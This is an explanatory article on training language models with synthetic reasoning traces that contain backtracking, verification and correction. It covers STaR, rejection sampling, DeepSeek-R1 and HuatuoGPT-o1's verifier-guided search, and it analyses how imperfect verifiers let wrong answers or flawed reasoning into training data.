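# Training language models on synthetic reasoning traces with backtracking, verification and correction

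## What are reflective reasoning traces, and why synthesise them?

A reflective reasoning trace is reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer, with at least one check, backtrack, change of approach or correction. Unlike an ordinary worked solution, which goes straight from question to answer, it contains a doubt or wrong turn and the model's response to it. Very little text of this kind exists for models to learn from, so since late 2024 many researchers have synthesised such traces, often with the help of other language models, and trained models on them.

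### Chains of thought

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. Models often get multi-step questions wrong when they have to answer straight away. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When prompted for only the answer, the model wrote 27. When the prompt included a worked example of a similar problem, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. They called these intermediate steps a *chain of thought*. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best score recorded at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

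When the same researchers had models write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) favour the explanation that the network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing steps first lets it do more computation before it answers.

### Training on examples and training on rewards

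Prompting does not change a model's parameters. To make a model reason in a certain way by default, developers adjust those parameters by training it to reproduce examples or by rewarding its own attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples. For a question $x$, a written trace $e$ and an answer $y$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(e, y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token, and training raises the probability of each token in the example. If the example contains a mistake, the tokens of the mistake become more likely too, unless the developers exclude them from the sum.

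Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on text it generates itself. The model attempts a question, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For reasoning tasks, the score usually comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, generally by comparing it with a known correct one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) had the model put its answers to maths problems in a fixed format so that a simple rule could compare them with the solution, and ran the model's code against test cases. Medical answers need a more flexible check because one condition can have several names, so *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used another language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether an answer matched the reference. None of these verifiers checks the reasoning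 that led to the result.

The arithmetic of the update is simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* the model writes 16 outputs for each question, and output $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight applies to the whole output, so if a correct output happened to include a check or a change of approach, that step becomes more likely along with the rest. If all 16 outputs are wrong, the rewards are identical and the question provides no training signal.

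### Keeping the traces that reach the right answer

SFT needs traces, which are slow and expensive for people to write. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write its own. They started with a pretrained model, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. The model wrote a trace and an answer for each question. They discarded every trace whose answer was wrong, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the improved model to write the next batch. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

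In this loop, questions the model cannot solve never contribute training data. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer $y$ into the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning reached that answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided. The model ordinarily samples a trace $r$ for a question $x$ from $p(r \mid x)$, but with the hint it samples from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where successful traces are much more common.

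The hints helped more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, than on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, their six-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times its size that was fine-tuned to answer directly. On GSM8K, it scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, and the hints yielded usable traces for only about 0.5% of the training questions.

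*Beyond Human Data* (2023) used the same cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran the cycle once and called this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had it write 100 solutions to every training question. They threw out solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the enlarged set raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling the solutions of several models raised it to 49.3%.

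The variety of correct solutions mattered more than their number. The 7B model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five were distinct. The 33B model produced nearly 89, of which fewer than three were distinct, and training on them did not improve it.

The general form is short. Write $p(\tau \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces trace $\tau$ for question $x$, and let $v(\tau, x)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the trace's answer and 0 if not. The kept traces then follow the distribution

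$$q(\tau \mid x) = \frac{p(\tau \mid x)\, v(\tau, x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x)\, v(\tau, x)$$

Rejected traces drop to zero, and dividing by $Z(x)$, the share of attempts that succeed, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. Fine-tuning then fits the model to $q$. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that penalises the model for giving low probability to traces that $q$ makes likely. (The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. In work on language models it often means something else, namely drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the best, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out.)

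This kind of filtering is closely related to RL. Zelikman and colleagues note that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the basic RL update also discards every failed attempt and raises the probability of every successful one. STaR approximates this update and collects its traces in large batches.

### What filtering leaves out

The formula also shows the method's limits. The filter multiplies the probability of every accepted trace by the same factor, $1/Z(x)$, so the proportions among accepted traces don't change. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a question, a model goes straight to the right answer 600 times, goes wrong but notices and recovers 10 times, and ends with a wrong answer 390 times. The filter keeps 610 traces, and recoveries rise only from 1% of the attempts to 1.6% of the traces kept. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, can shift the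 balance somewhat, but it can't add a kind of trace that the model didn't write.

An ordinary model writes few recoveries because its training text contains few. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which didn't work. The published solution is easy to find online, but explanations of why the convex hull fails are not. They argue that textbooks print the proof and leave out the search that produced it. *o1-Coder* (2024) makes the same point about text in general. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined 200,000 documents of mathematical training text and found that checks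 and backtracks were infrequent even there.

Hints do not obviously help with this. A model that already has the answer has little reason to make mistakes, so its traces are likely to be at least as direct as before. Training on revisions did not look promising at first either. Yuan and colleagues added them to their data in 2023 and saw little or no improvement. To get many examples of recovery, one has to produce them deliberately. One way, used by Chen and colleagues, is to keep a rejected attempt and have a model continue it until the verifier accepts the result.

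### Four ways to reconsider

Chen and colleagues use four moves: backtracking, exploring a new path, verification and correction. All four appear in this invented trace for the question "A hall has 18 rows of 35 seats, and 7 rows are closed. How many seats are open?"

| Text of the trace | Move |
|---|---|
| 18 × 35 = 630 seats in all. Seven rows out of 18 is about 39%, and 39% of 630 is 245.7, which is not a whole number of seats. | (first attempt) |
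| Go back to the 630 and count the closed seats directly. 7 × 35 = 235, and 630 − 235 = 395. | Backtracking |
| Check: every row has 35 seats, so the answer should divide by 35. But 395 ÷ 35 leaves a remainder of 10. | Verification |
| 7 × 35 is 245, not 235. So 630 − 245 = 385. | Correction |
| Try it without the total. 18 − 7 = 11 rows stay open, and 11 × 35 = 385. | Exploring a new path |

Backtracking returns to an earlier point and continues differently. The trace keeps the 630 and drops the percentage, which was clumsy but not false. Exploring a new path restarts from the question alone. Here it reaches the same number and so serves as a check, but it can also lead away from a wrong one. Correction keeps the current method but replaces a faulty step and whatever depended on it. Verification tests a result and need not change anything, though in Chen and colleagues' version a verification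 step ends by stating an answer, which may be new.

Verification in this sense is something the model writes. It is different from the verifier, which has access to the correct answer. The check in the table uses only the information in the question, which is all a model has when it is given a new problem.

Other researchers define these terms differently. Xiang and colleagues define backtracking as abandoning a line of reasoning before it is complete and returning to any earlier state. Gandhi and colleagues count any explicit revision of an approach after an error is found, which would include some of what Chen and colleagues call correction or a new path. Counts of "backtracks" from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

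### Longer is not the same as reflective

Reflective traces tend to be long because reconsidering takes words, but length alone doesn't make a trace reflective. Adding up forty prices takes dozens of steps and can be done without any reconsideration, while the trace above contains four reconsiderations in a few lines.

Extra length alone does not appear to improve accuracy much. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy stayed at about the level of answering directly. Gandhi and colleagues ran a similar control in training, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that gained little from RL on a number puzzle called Countdown. Before RL, they fine-tuned it on one of several sets of traces. When the traces were full of checks and backtracks, the model went on to match a Qwen model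 of the same size, which reached about 60% accuracy. When they were placeholder tokens of the same length, it reached only 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without fine-tuning.

Meaningless filler is a weak baseline, so beating it does not show that reflective reasoning is better than careful linear reasoning. Another of their experiments tests this more directly. Before RL, they trained the same Llama model on 8.3 million tokens of reworked mathematical text that was either rich in reflective and other problem-solving behaviours or nearly free of them. Only the rich version brought the model up to Qwen's level. However, the two versions differed in more than backtracking, since the behaviours also included setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

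### From o1 to reinforcement learning

Interest in such traces rose sharply after September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 had learned through RL to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one was failing. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 papers of AIME, a maths competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published a few sample chains of thought but showed users only summaries of the rest. It did not publish the training data either, so outsiders who wanted to reproduce the behaviour had to make their own examples.

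Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, reported a first attempt within a month. They fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model on 327 traces that included trial and error, reflection and backtracking, a method they called "journey learning". The model scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, than the same model fine-tuned on direct solutions. The gain is large for so few examples, but the experiment was small. The traces came from search trees, in which a program tries many next steps and records which ones lead to a correct answer. These trees include dead ends but no text reflecting on them. According to the sequel, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the team added this reflection by having language models analyse the earlier steps and identify the errors.

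In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* showed that a model could acquire the behaviour without such examples. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero with RL alone, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. But the responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a small SFT stage on thousands of long traces before RL. It then used rejection sampling again, this time to collect 600,000 correct reasoning samples for another round of SFT, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes.

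During 2025, RL became the main way to train reasoning models, often after a short SFT stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1's training as the de facto reference, and says that DeepSeek-AI kept the first set of examples small to avoid constraining the style of reasoning that RL would find. Rejection sampling is also still used. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, applies it between two stages of RL and uses a second language model to remove traces that reach a correct answer but are repetitive or incoherent.

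In many cases, synthetic reflective traces are now used to prepare a model for RL rather than to replace it. They remain useful because RL can strengthen only behaviours that appear in the model's successful attempts. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model that seldom checked its work or backtracked at the start still seldom did so after 250 steps of RL.

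## How is a trace extended until a verifier accepts it?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned HuatuoGPT-o1 on traces written by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered a problem wrongly, they told it the answer was wrong and had it continue from there, up to three times, until a verifier accepted the result. Their 2024 preprint describes the procedure and includes the prompts. The published version, *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), corrects two small errors in the procedure and adds counts of how often each step succeeded.

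### From exam questions to open-ended problems

Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions. They first removed short questions and any question that three small models (Gemma2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) all answered correctly. Next they removed questions that ask for the incorrect option or have several correct answers. They then used GPT-4o to remove questions that were too simple, ambiguous or impossible to rephrase without options. About 40,000 questions remained.

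GPT-4o rewrote each of these as an open-ended problem with a short reference answer. One of the original questions describes a 30-year-old woman with fever, chills and jaundice after a trip to India, and asks for the most severe complication of her condition. The options are heart block, facial paralysis, cerebral oedema (swelling of the brain) and aplastic crisis. The rewritten problem has the same description without the options, and its reference answer is cerebral oedema.

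Chen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options because a model can easily guess among them. Their search would have made guessing even easier, since each attempt at a problem allows a first answer and up to three extensions, or four answers in all. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would always reach the correct one, however poor its reasoning.

Removing the easy questions also raises the share of traces that contain a recovery, because a trace has none when GPT-4o answers correctly on its first attempt. Chen and colleagues used half of the 40,000 problems for SFT and the other half for RL. They also added 4,000 questions in their original multiple-choice form to help the model generalise.

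### The search

Write $x$ for a problem and $y^*$ for its reference answer. GPT-4o first writes some reasoning $e_0$ and an answer $y_0$:

$$e_0, y_0 = \text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)$$

The verifier, which is GPT-4o with a different prompt, then returns True or False. If it returns False, the search program draws one of the four strategies at random (backtracking, exploring new paths, verification or correction). Under the drawn strategy $k_i$, GPT-4o writes the next piece of reasoning and the next answer:

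$$e_i, y_i = \text{LLM}_{k_i}(x, [e_0, y_0, \dots, e_{i-1}, y_{i-1}])$$

The input includes everything written so far. By the third extension, GPT-4o has three earlier pieces of reasoning and three rejected answers in front of it. If the answer after the third extension is still wrong, the program throws the whole attempt away and starts again from the bare problem. After three failed attempts it drops the problem. In outline:

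```
for each problem x with reference answer y*:
    repeat up to 3 times:
        write e0, y0 from x
        i = 0
        while the verifier rejects y_i and i < 3:
            i = i + 1
            draw a strategy k
            write e_i, y_i from x, k and everything so far
        if the verifier accepts y_i:
            rewrite e0, y0, ..., e_i, y_i as one monologue
            write a final response from the monologue
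            save both and move on to the next problem
    if no attempt succeeded, drop x
```

In the published version, the only restriction on the random draw is that backtracking requires $i \geq 2$. This follows from how Chen and colleagues define backtracking, as a return to earlier reasoning $e_j$ with $j < i - 1$, which means going back past the most recent attempt. At the first extension, $i = 1$ and only $e_0$ exists, so there is nothing further back to return to. At the second, GPT-4o can skip $e_1$ and continue from $e_0$. The preprint has $i \leq 2$, which contradicts the definition and is evidently a misprint.

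The preprint's other, more confusing slip is that its pseudocode extends the trace without first checking the initial answer, $y_0$. Anyone who implemented it literally would ask GPT-4o to repair answers that were already right. In the published version, the verifier checks $y_0$ first, and the program keeps the trace unchanged if the answer is correct. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' report that 12,677 of the 20,466 traces in the SFT set have no extension.

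### What the prompts contain

For the first answer, GPT-4o is prompted to write a list of titled thinking steps, a final conclusion, and then a verification of that conclusion. If the check fails, it should go back to thinking before it finishes. Even a trace without extensions should therefore be reflective in the sense that it contains a written check, usually one that confirms the answer.

The four prompts for extensions are almost identical. Each contains the problem and the previous reasoning, followed by a claim that the user has "manually reviewed the reasoning" and found the final conclusion to be false. GPT-4o must begin with a new verification step whose result agrees with that verdict. The prompts differ only in how GPT-4o should proceed from there:

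| Strategy | Instruction for the next step |
|---|---|
| Backtracking | Revisit earlier points in the reasoning |
| Exploring new paths | Try new approaches to the problem |
| Correction | Make precise corrections to earlier flaws |
| Verification | Carry out a thorough validation |

Every prompt ends by asking for a new final conclusion. (The manual review is a fiction, since the verdict comes from a model.)

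GPT-4o is thus told that its answer is wrong, but not why or what the correct answer is. It has to supply the reason itself. This is rather odd under the verification strategy, because GPT-4o is asked to check a result it already knows is wrong. The doubt it writes into the trace comes after the verdict, which affects whether readers can take that doubt at face value.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) had already described a similar loop for graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours.

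In one of the experiment's five conditions, the model was told only that its answer was incorrect and could try again for up to 15 rounds, with the whole exchange still in its input. The experiment's verifier could also list every pair of connected points that shared a colour. Chen and colleagues' verifier cannot give equivalent feedback, because a reference diagnosis shows that an answer is wrong but does not locate the faulty step.

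The released code may not follow the printed prompts exactly. The example command in Chen and colleagues' README allows one attempt and two extensions, and it turns on an option called `efficient_search` that their description of the method does not mention. The appendix shows that the method as described withholds the correct answer from the generator, but not that the script always does. If the script did reveal the answer, any extension written afterward would resemble the hinted traces in STaR.

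### One patient, four answers

Chen and colleagues illustrate the search with the case of a 51-year-old man who has become increasingly breathless and tired over two months. His heartbeat is irregular, and his ECG lacks the P waves that normally precede each beat. An ultrasound shows an enlarged left ventricle that pumps out only 40% of its blood with each beat. The task is to identify the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

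| Step | Strategy | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (first attempt) | Heart muscle disease caused by alcohol | Rejected |
| 1 | Verification | Heart muscle disease caused by poor blood supply | Rejected |
| 2 | Correction | Heart muscle disease caused by alcohol | Rejected |
| 3 | Exploring new paths | Heart muscle disease caused by chronic supraventricular tachycardia | Accepted |

In the second extension, GPT-4o returns to an answer that the verifier had already rejected, although that answer and its reasoning were still in the input. A False verdict therefore does not reliably stop it from repeating an answer. It first considers the irregular rhythm in the third extension, although this clue was in the problem from the start. An irregular heartbeat without P waves is the usual sign of atrial fibrillation, and months of a fast heartbeat can weaken the heart muscle. The third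 extension was the last one allowed, and another wrong answer would have restarted the search.

It is hard to tell from this example how much the strategies contribute. "Verification" produced a different diagnosis, "correction" restored the old one, and the new path may have succeeded because the verifier had already rejected the two more obvious causes. Chen and colleagues do not report success rates for each strategy.

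### Rewriting the attempts as one monologue

At this point the trace is a series of separate, formatted attempts with titles. GPT-4o rewrites the series as a single piece of informal reasoning $\hat{e}$, which Chen and colleagues call a complex chain of thought:

$$\hat{e} = \text{LLM}_{\text{Reformat}}([e_0, y_0, \dots, e_i, y_i])$$

The prompt instructs GPT-4o to expand the content, enrich the reasoning, and make the text closer to natural human thinking, with each thought on its own line, no titles, and casual transitions such as "hmm", "oh", "also" and "wait". In the cardiac example, however, the text shrank from 1,565 tokens in the search to 758 in the monologue.

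The monologue keeps all four answers. The first is alcohol, followed by a question about whether this was too hasty. The second is poor blood supply, followed by the objection that the man has no typical chest pain. The third is alcohol again, because it fits the overall picture. The fourth, introduced with "Not so fast", is that the irregular rhythm itself could be the cause. The changes of mind look spontaneous, and a reader would not guess that a verifier had rejected the first three answers.

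Chen and colleagues state that the rewriting preserves the whole reflective process. However, the prompt does not tell GPT-4o to keep every rejected answer or their original order, so whether these are preserved depends on how GPT-4o handles each case.

GPT-4o then writes the final response $\hat{y}$, the part addressed to the user, from the problem and the monologue:

$$\hat{y} = \text{LLM}_{\text{Response}}(x, \hat{e})$$

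For the cardiac patient, the response is a 155-token explanation that gives the accepted diagnosis and the findings that support it. It doesn't need to mention the rejected diagnoses, which belong to the reasoning.

The algorithm does not run the verifier again after either rewriting step. The verdict applies to $y_i$, but the model trains on $\hat{e}$ and $\hat{y}$, whose wording can differ. In the paper's illustration of the woman who had been to India, the monologue ends with a diagnosis of cerebral oedema, while the diagnosis in the final response is cerebral malaria, a related but different condition. Checking $\hat{y}$ as well would require one more verifier call per trace.

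### What the loss trains

The saved examples have the form $(x, \hat{e}, \hat{y})$. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct on them for three passes, using the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\hat{e}, \hat{y} \mid x)$$

Training covers the whole monologue, including the wrong attempts. Training on the cardiac example therefore makes the model more likely to blame alcohol when it reads this patient's description. It also makes the model more likely to reconsider after blaming alcohol, which is the only one of the two effects that is useful in itself.

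Chen and colleagues include all the wrong attempts in the loss. Excluding them would have let the model learn to continue from a mistake without learning to make one. The first candidate answer is wrong in 7,789 of their 20,466 traces (38%). GPT-4o made these mistakes, and a LLaMA model would not necessarily make the same ones.

### How many problems yield a trace

A simple calculation shows what the limits of three extensions and three attempts achieve. Suppose the first answer is right with probability 0.5, and each extension repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.3. An attempt fails only if the first answer and all three extensions are wrong:

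$$0.5 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.17$$

One attempt therefore succeeds about 83% of the time. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability $0.17^3$, about 0.005, so about 99.5% of problems yield a trace. About 60% of the successful attempts ($0.5 / 0.83$) need no extension.

The actual counts from Chen and colleagues are close to this for the number of extensions, but not for the number of attempts:

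| | Calculated | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with no extension | 60% | 62% |
| Traces with one extension | 18% | 19% |
| Traces with two extensions | 13% | 12% |
| Traces with three extensions | 9% | 7% |
| Problems solved on the first attempt | 83% | 85% |
| Problems solved on the second attempt | 14% | 8% |
| Problems solved on the third attempt | 2% | 3% |
| Problems dropped | 0.5% | 4% |

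The attempts are evidently not independent. The first attempt failed on 15% of problems. The second solved only about half of those, and the third solved fewer than half of the rest. Some problems are harder for GPT-4o than others, and starting again does not change that. The 4% that drop out are the hardest, so the training set is slightly easier than the set of problems that went into the search.

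The same figures give a rough repair rate. If first attempts have the same mix of depths as the whole data set, the first and second extensions each repair about a third of the wrong answers that reach them, and the third repairs about 28%. These rates could come from careful reconsideration or from working through a short list of plausible diagnoses. With four diagnoses, for example, ruling out one leaves a one-in-three chance of picking the right one next.

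Backtracking in the strict sense must be uncommon, because the program can draw it only from the second extension onwards, and only 3,905 traces (19% of the total) reached a second extension. If all four strategies were equally likely and equally successful, about 6% of the traces would contain a backtracking step.

Allowing more extensions would produce more such steps, but GPT-4o has to read everything written so far at each extension. If every attempt at an answer is about equally long, three extensions require it to read $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ answers' worth of text, and six extensions require 21. Chen and colleagues say they stop at three and start again because of this extra reading. They also tried a limit of six on 4,000 examples. The average length of the reasoning rose from 564 to 977 tokens, and accuracy on MedQA after SFT rose from 64.6% to 67.1%. The higher limit changes the length,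 the number of reconsiderations and possibly the choice of problems, so it is unclear which of these caused the gain.

### Why this is not plain rejection sampling

Restarting after a failed attempt is ordinary rejection sampling, since the program discards everything and the next attempt starts with no record of the rejected answers. By contrast, when a trace is extended within an attempt, the verdict becomes part of GPT-4o's input for the next step.

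In plain rejection sampling, the verdict only decides which finished traces to keep. With extension, for a given sequence of strategies, the probability of reaching an accepted answer after $i$ extensions by a particular route is

$$p_{\text{init}}(e_0, y_0 \mid x) \prod_{j=1}^{i} p_{k_j}(e_j, y_j \mid x, h_{j-1}, y_{j-1} \text{ is false})$$

where $h_{j-1}$ is everything written before step $j$, the verifier rejects $y_0$ to $y_{i-1}$, and it accepts $y_i$. The verdict now stands to the right of the bar, among the things on which the next piece of text depends. GPT-4o writes passages that it might hardly ever write if left alone, because without the prompt it would usually have stopped at $y_0$.

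Extending failed traces rather than discarding them greatly increases the share of traces that contain a recovery. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, filtering kept 610 traces, of which 1.6% contained a recovery. If each of the 390 failures instead gets up to three extensions, each with a 0.3 probability of repair, about 256 of them end in an accepted answer. This gives 866 traces, of which 31% contain a recovery.

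Generating fresh answers may be a better way to obtain a correct one than extending a trace. If each fresh answer has a 0.5 probability of being correct, four independent ones would include a correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 83% for one answer and three extensions. They would also take less computation, because GPT-4o would not have to process its earlier attempts again. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, which narrows the gap and could reverse it on hard problems. But fresh answers would mostly be direct solutions, which Chen and colleagues could already get easily.

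Extending a trace gives the generator more information than unaided sampling but less than the hints in STaR. A hint contains the correct answer $y^*$, whereas a False verdict only rules out one answer, so GPT-4o still has to find the right one and can fail. The verdicts also determine where the trace ends. GPT-4o could be just as confident in the second diagnosis as in the fourth, but the training example ends at the fourth because the verifier accepted it. HuatuoGPT-o1 has no verifier when it answers a new question, so it has to use its own text to determine when to recheck an answer and when to stop.

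## What can go wrong when a verifier decides what is kept?

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). It can also accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, because most verifiers check only the answer. Any method that filters traces has these problems, but extending rejected traces makes false acceptances more frequent and false rejections more harmful.

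### What each kind of verifier can miss

| Verifier | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer is the same text or number as the reference | Right answers in another form, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" |
| Code execution | Whether a program passes a set of tests | Bugs that none of the tests trigger |
| Model with a reference answer | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | Near misses, such as a closely related diagnosis |
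| Step checker | Whether each step follows from what came before | Steps that the checker misreads or translates badly |
| Model without a reference answer | Whether the answer looks right to the model | Mistakes that the model would make itself |

Exact match errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a maths answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions. Acceptance also depends heavily on configuration, with four set-ups of common maths checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

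Tests of code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

A model that has a reference answer handles synonyms better than a rule-based checker, but it often accepts wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model verifier had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. For fields where rules alone are too strict, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends applying the rule first and using a model only to check the answers that the rule rejects.

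A model without a reference answer has more trouble telling correct solutions from wrong ones as the solutions get more convincing. One such model in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

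### How accurate was the medical verifier?

To test GPT-4o as a verifier, Chen and colleagues labelled 200 cases by hand. GPT-4o was right in 96.5% of cases from the search for SFT traces (stage 1) and 94.5% of cases from RL (stage 2), while exact match was right in only 70.5% and 74.5%. Their version of exact match looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response, so it can reject a correct answer that uses a synonym and accept a response that mentions the right diagnosis but rejects it. An 8B model they fine-tuned on 20,000 verdicts was right more than 90% of the time.

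On these figures, GPT-4o is clearly more accurate than exact match in medicine, but how often it accepts a wrong answer is less clear. Its 96.5% accuracy is 7 errors in 200, and with a sample of that size the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

### Retrying multiplies false acceptances

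Suppose that GPT-4o never finds the right answer to a problem, and that the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability $f$. If it checks $n$ answers, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The search allows three attempts with up to four answers each, so $n = 12$. If $f$ is 3.5%, then $1 - 0.965^{12} \approx 0.35$, so a problem that GPT-4o cannot solve would still enter the training data about 35% of the time, with a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

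If Chen and colleagues had kept the four answer options in the exam questions, at least one of 12 random guesses would have passed even a perfect verifier about 97% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{12}$).

The 35% figure assumes that the whole 3.5% error rate is false acceptance. If all seven errors were false rejections, none of these problems would get through. If all seven were false acceptances and half of the 200 answers were wrong, $f$ would be 7% and the 35% would rise to about 58%.

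The calculation also assumes that the 12 verdicts are independent and that $f$ is the same each time. But GPT-4o sometimes repeats a rejected answer, as it did with the cardiac patient, and the verifier will then probably repeat its verdict. If all 12 answers were identical and the verifier were consistent, the 12 checks would amount to one, and the probability would stay at 3.5%. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes similar repetition in a Qwen model, which often fails on some maths problems and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time.

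Consistent verifier errors can also make things worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every try. If a problem has one wrong answer that always passes, the generator only has to produce it once in 12 tries for it to be kept.

The counts of extensions and restarts in the previous section give a rough estimate of how many traces in HuatuoGPT-o1's whole data set end in a wrong answer. The verifier rejected about 1.65 answers per problem, roughly 0.6 in successful attempts and 1.0 in failed ones. If these were 96.5% of all wrong answers, the verifier missed about 0.06 per problem, and about 6% of the saved traces end in a wrong answer. The share would be about 4% for traces without an extension and 10% for traces with one, which are the traces meant to teach correction.

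*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern in programming, where the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a solution that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

### Rejecting a right answer

In plain rejection sampling, a false rejection discards a good trace. This can happen often. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, in which 38.5% were correct.

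In the extension loop, a false rejection also produces misleading text, because GPT-4o has to agree with the verdict. Suppose it answers "heart attack" and an exact-match verifier rejects this because the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". GPT-4o then has to explain what is wrong with a correct diagnosis. If it next gives the same diagnosis in the reference wording, the verifier accepts the trace, and the model trains on an invented objection. This would probably be common with exact match and should be much rarer with GPT-4o as the verifier, but some of the "corrections" in the data may still start from a right answer.

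### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker would accept lucky guesses. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical model trained with RL, notes that a model can choose the correct option on an exam question through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which a check of the final letter cannot detect.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The solutions came from a small Qwen model trained with answer-only rewards. Some errors were harmless by coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In other cases, the model tested a few values and declared a general rule. In a "miracle step", the reasoning breaks down and the correct result appears without derivation.

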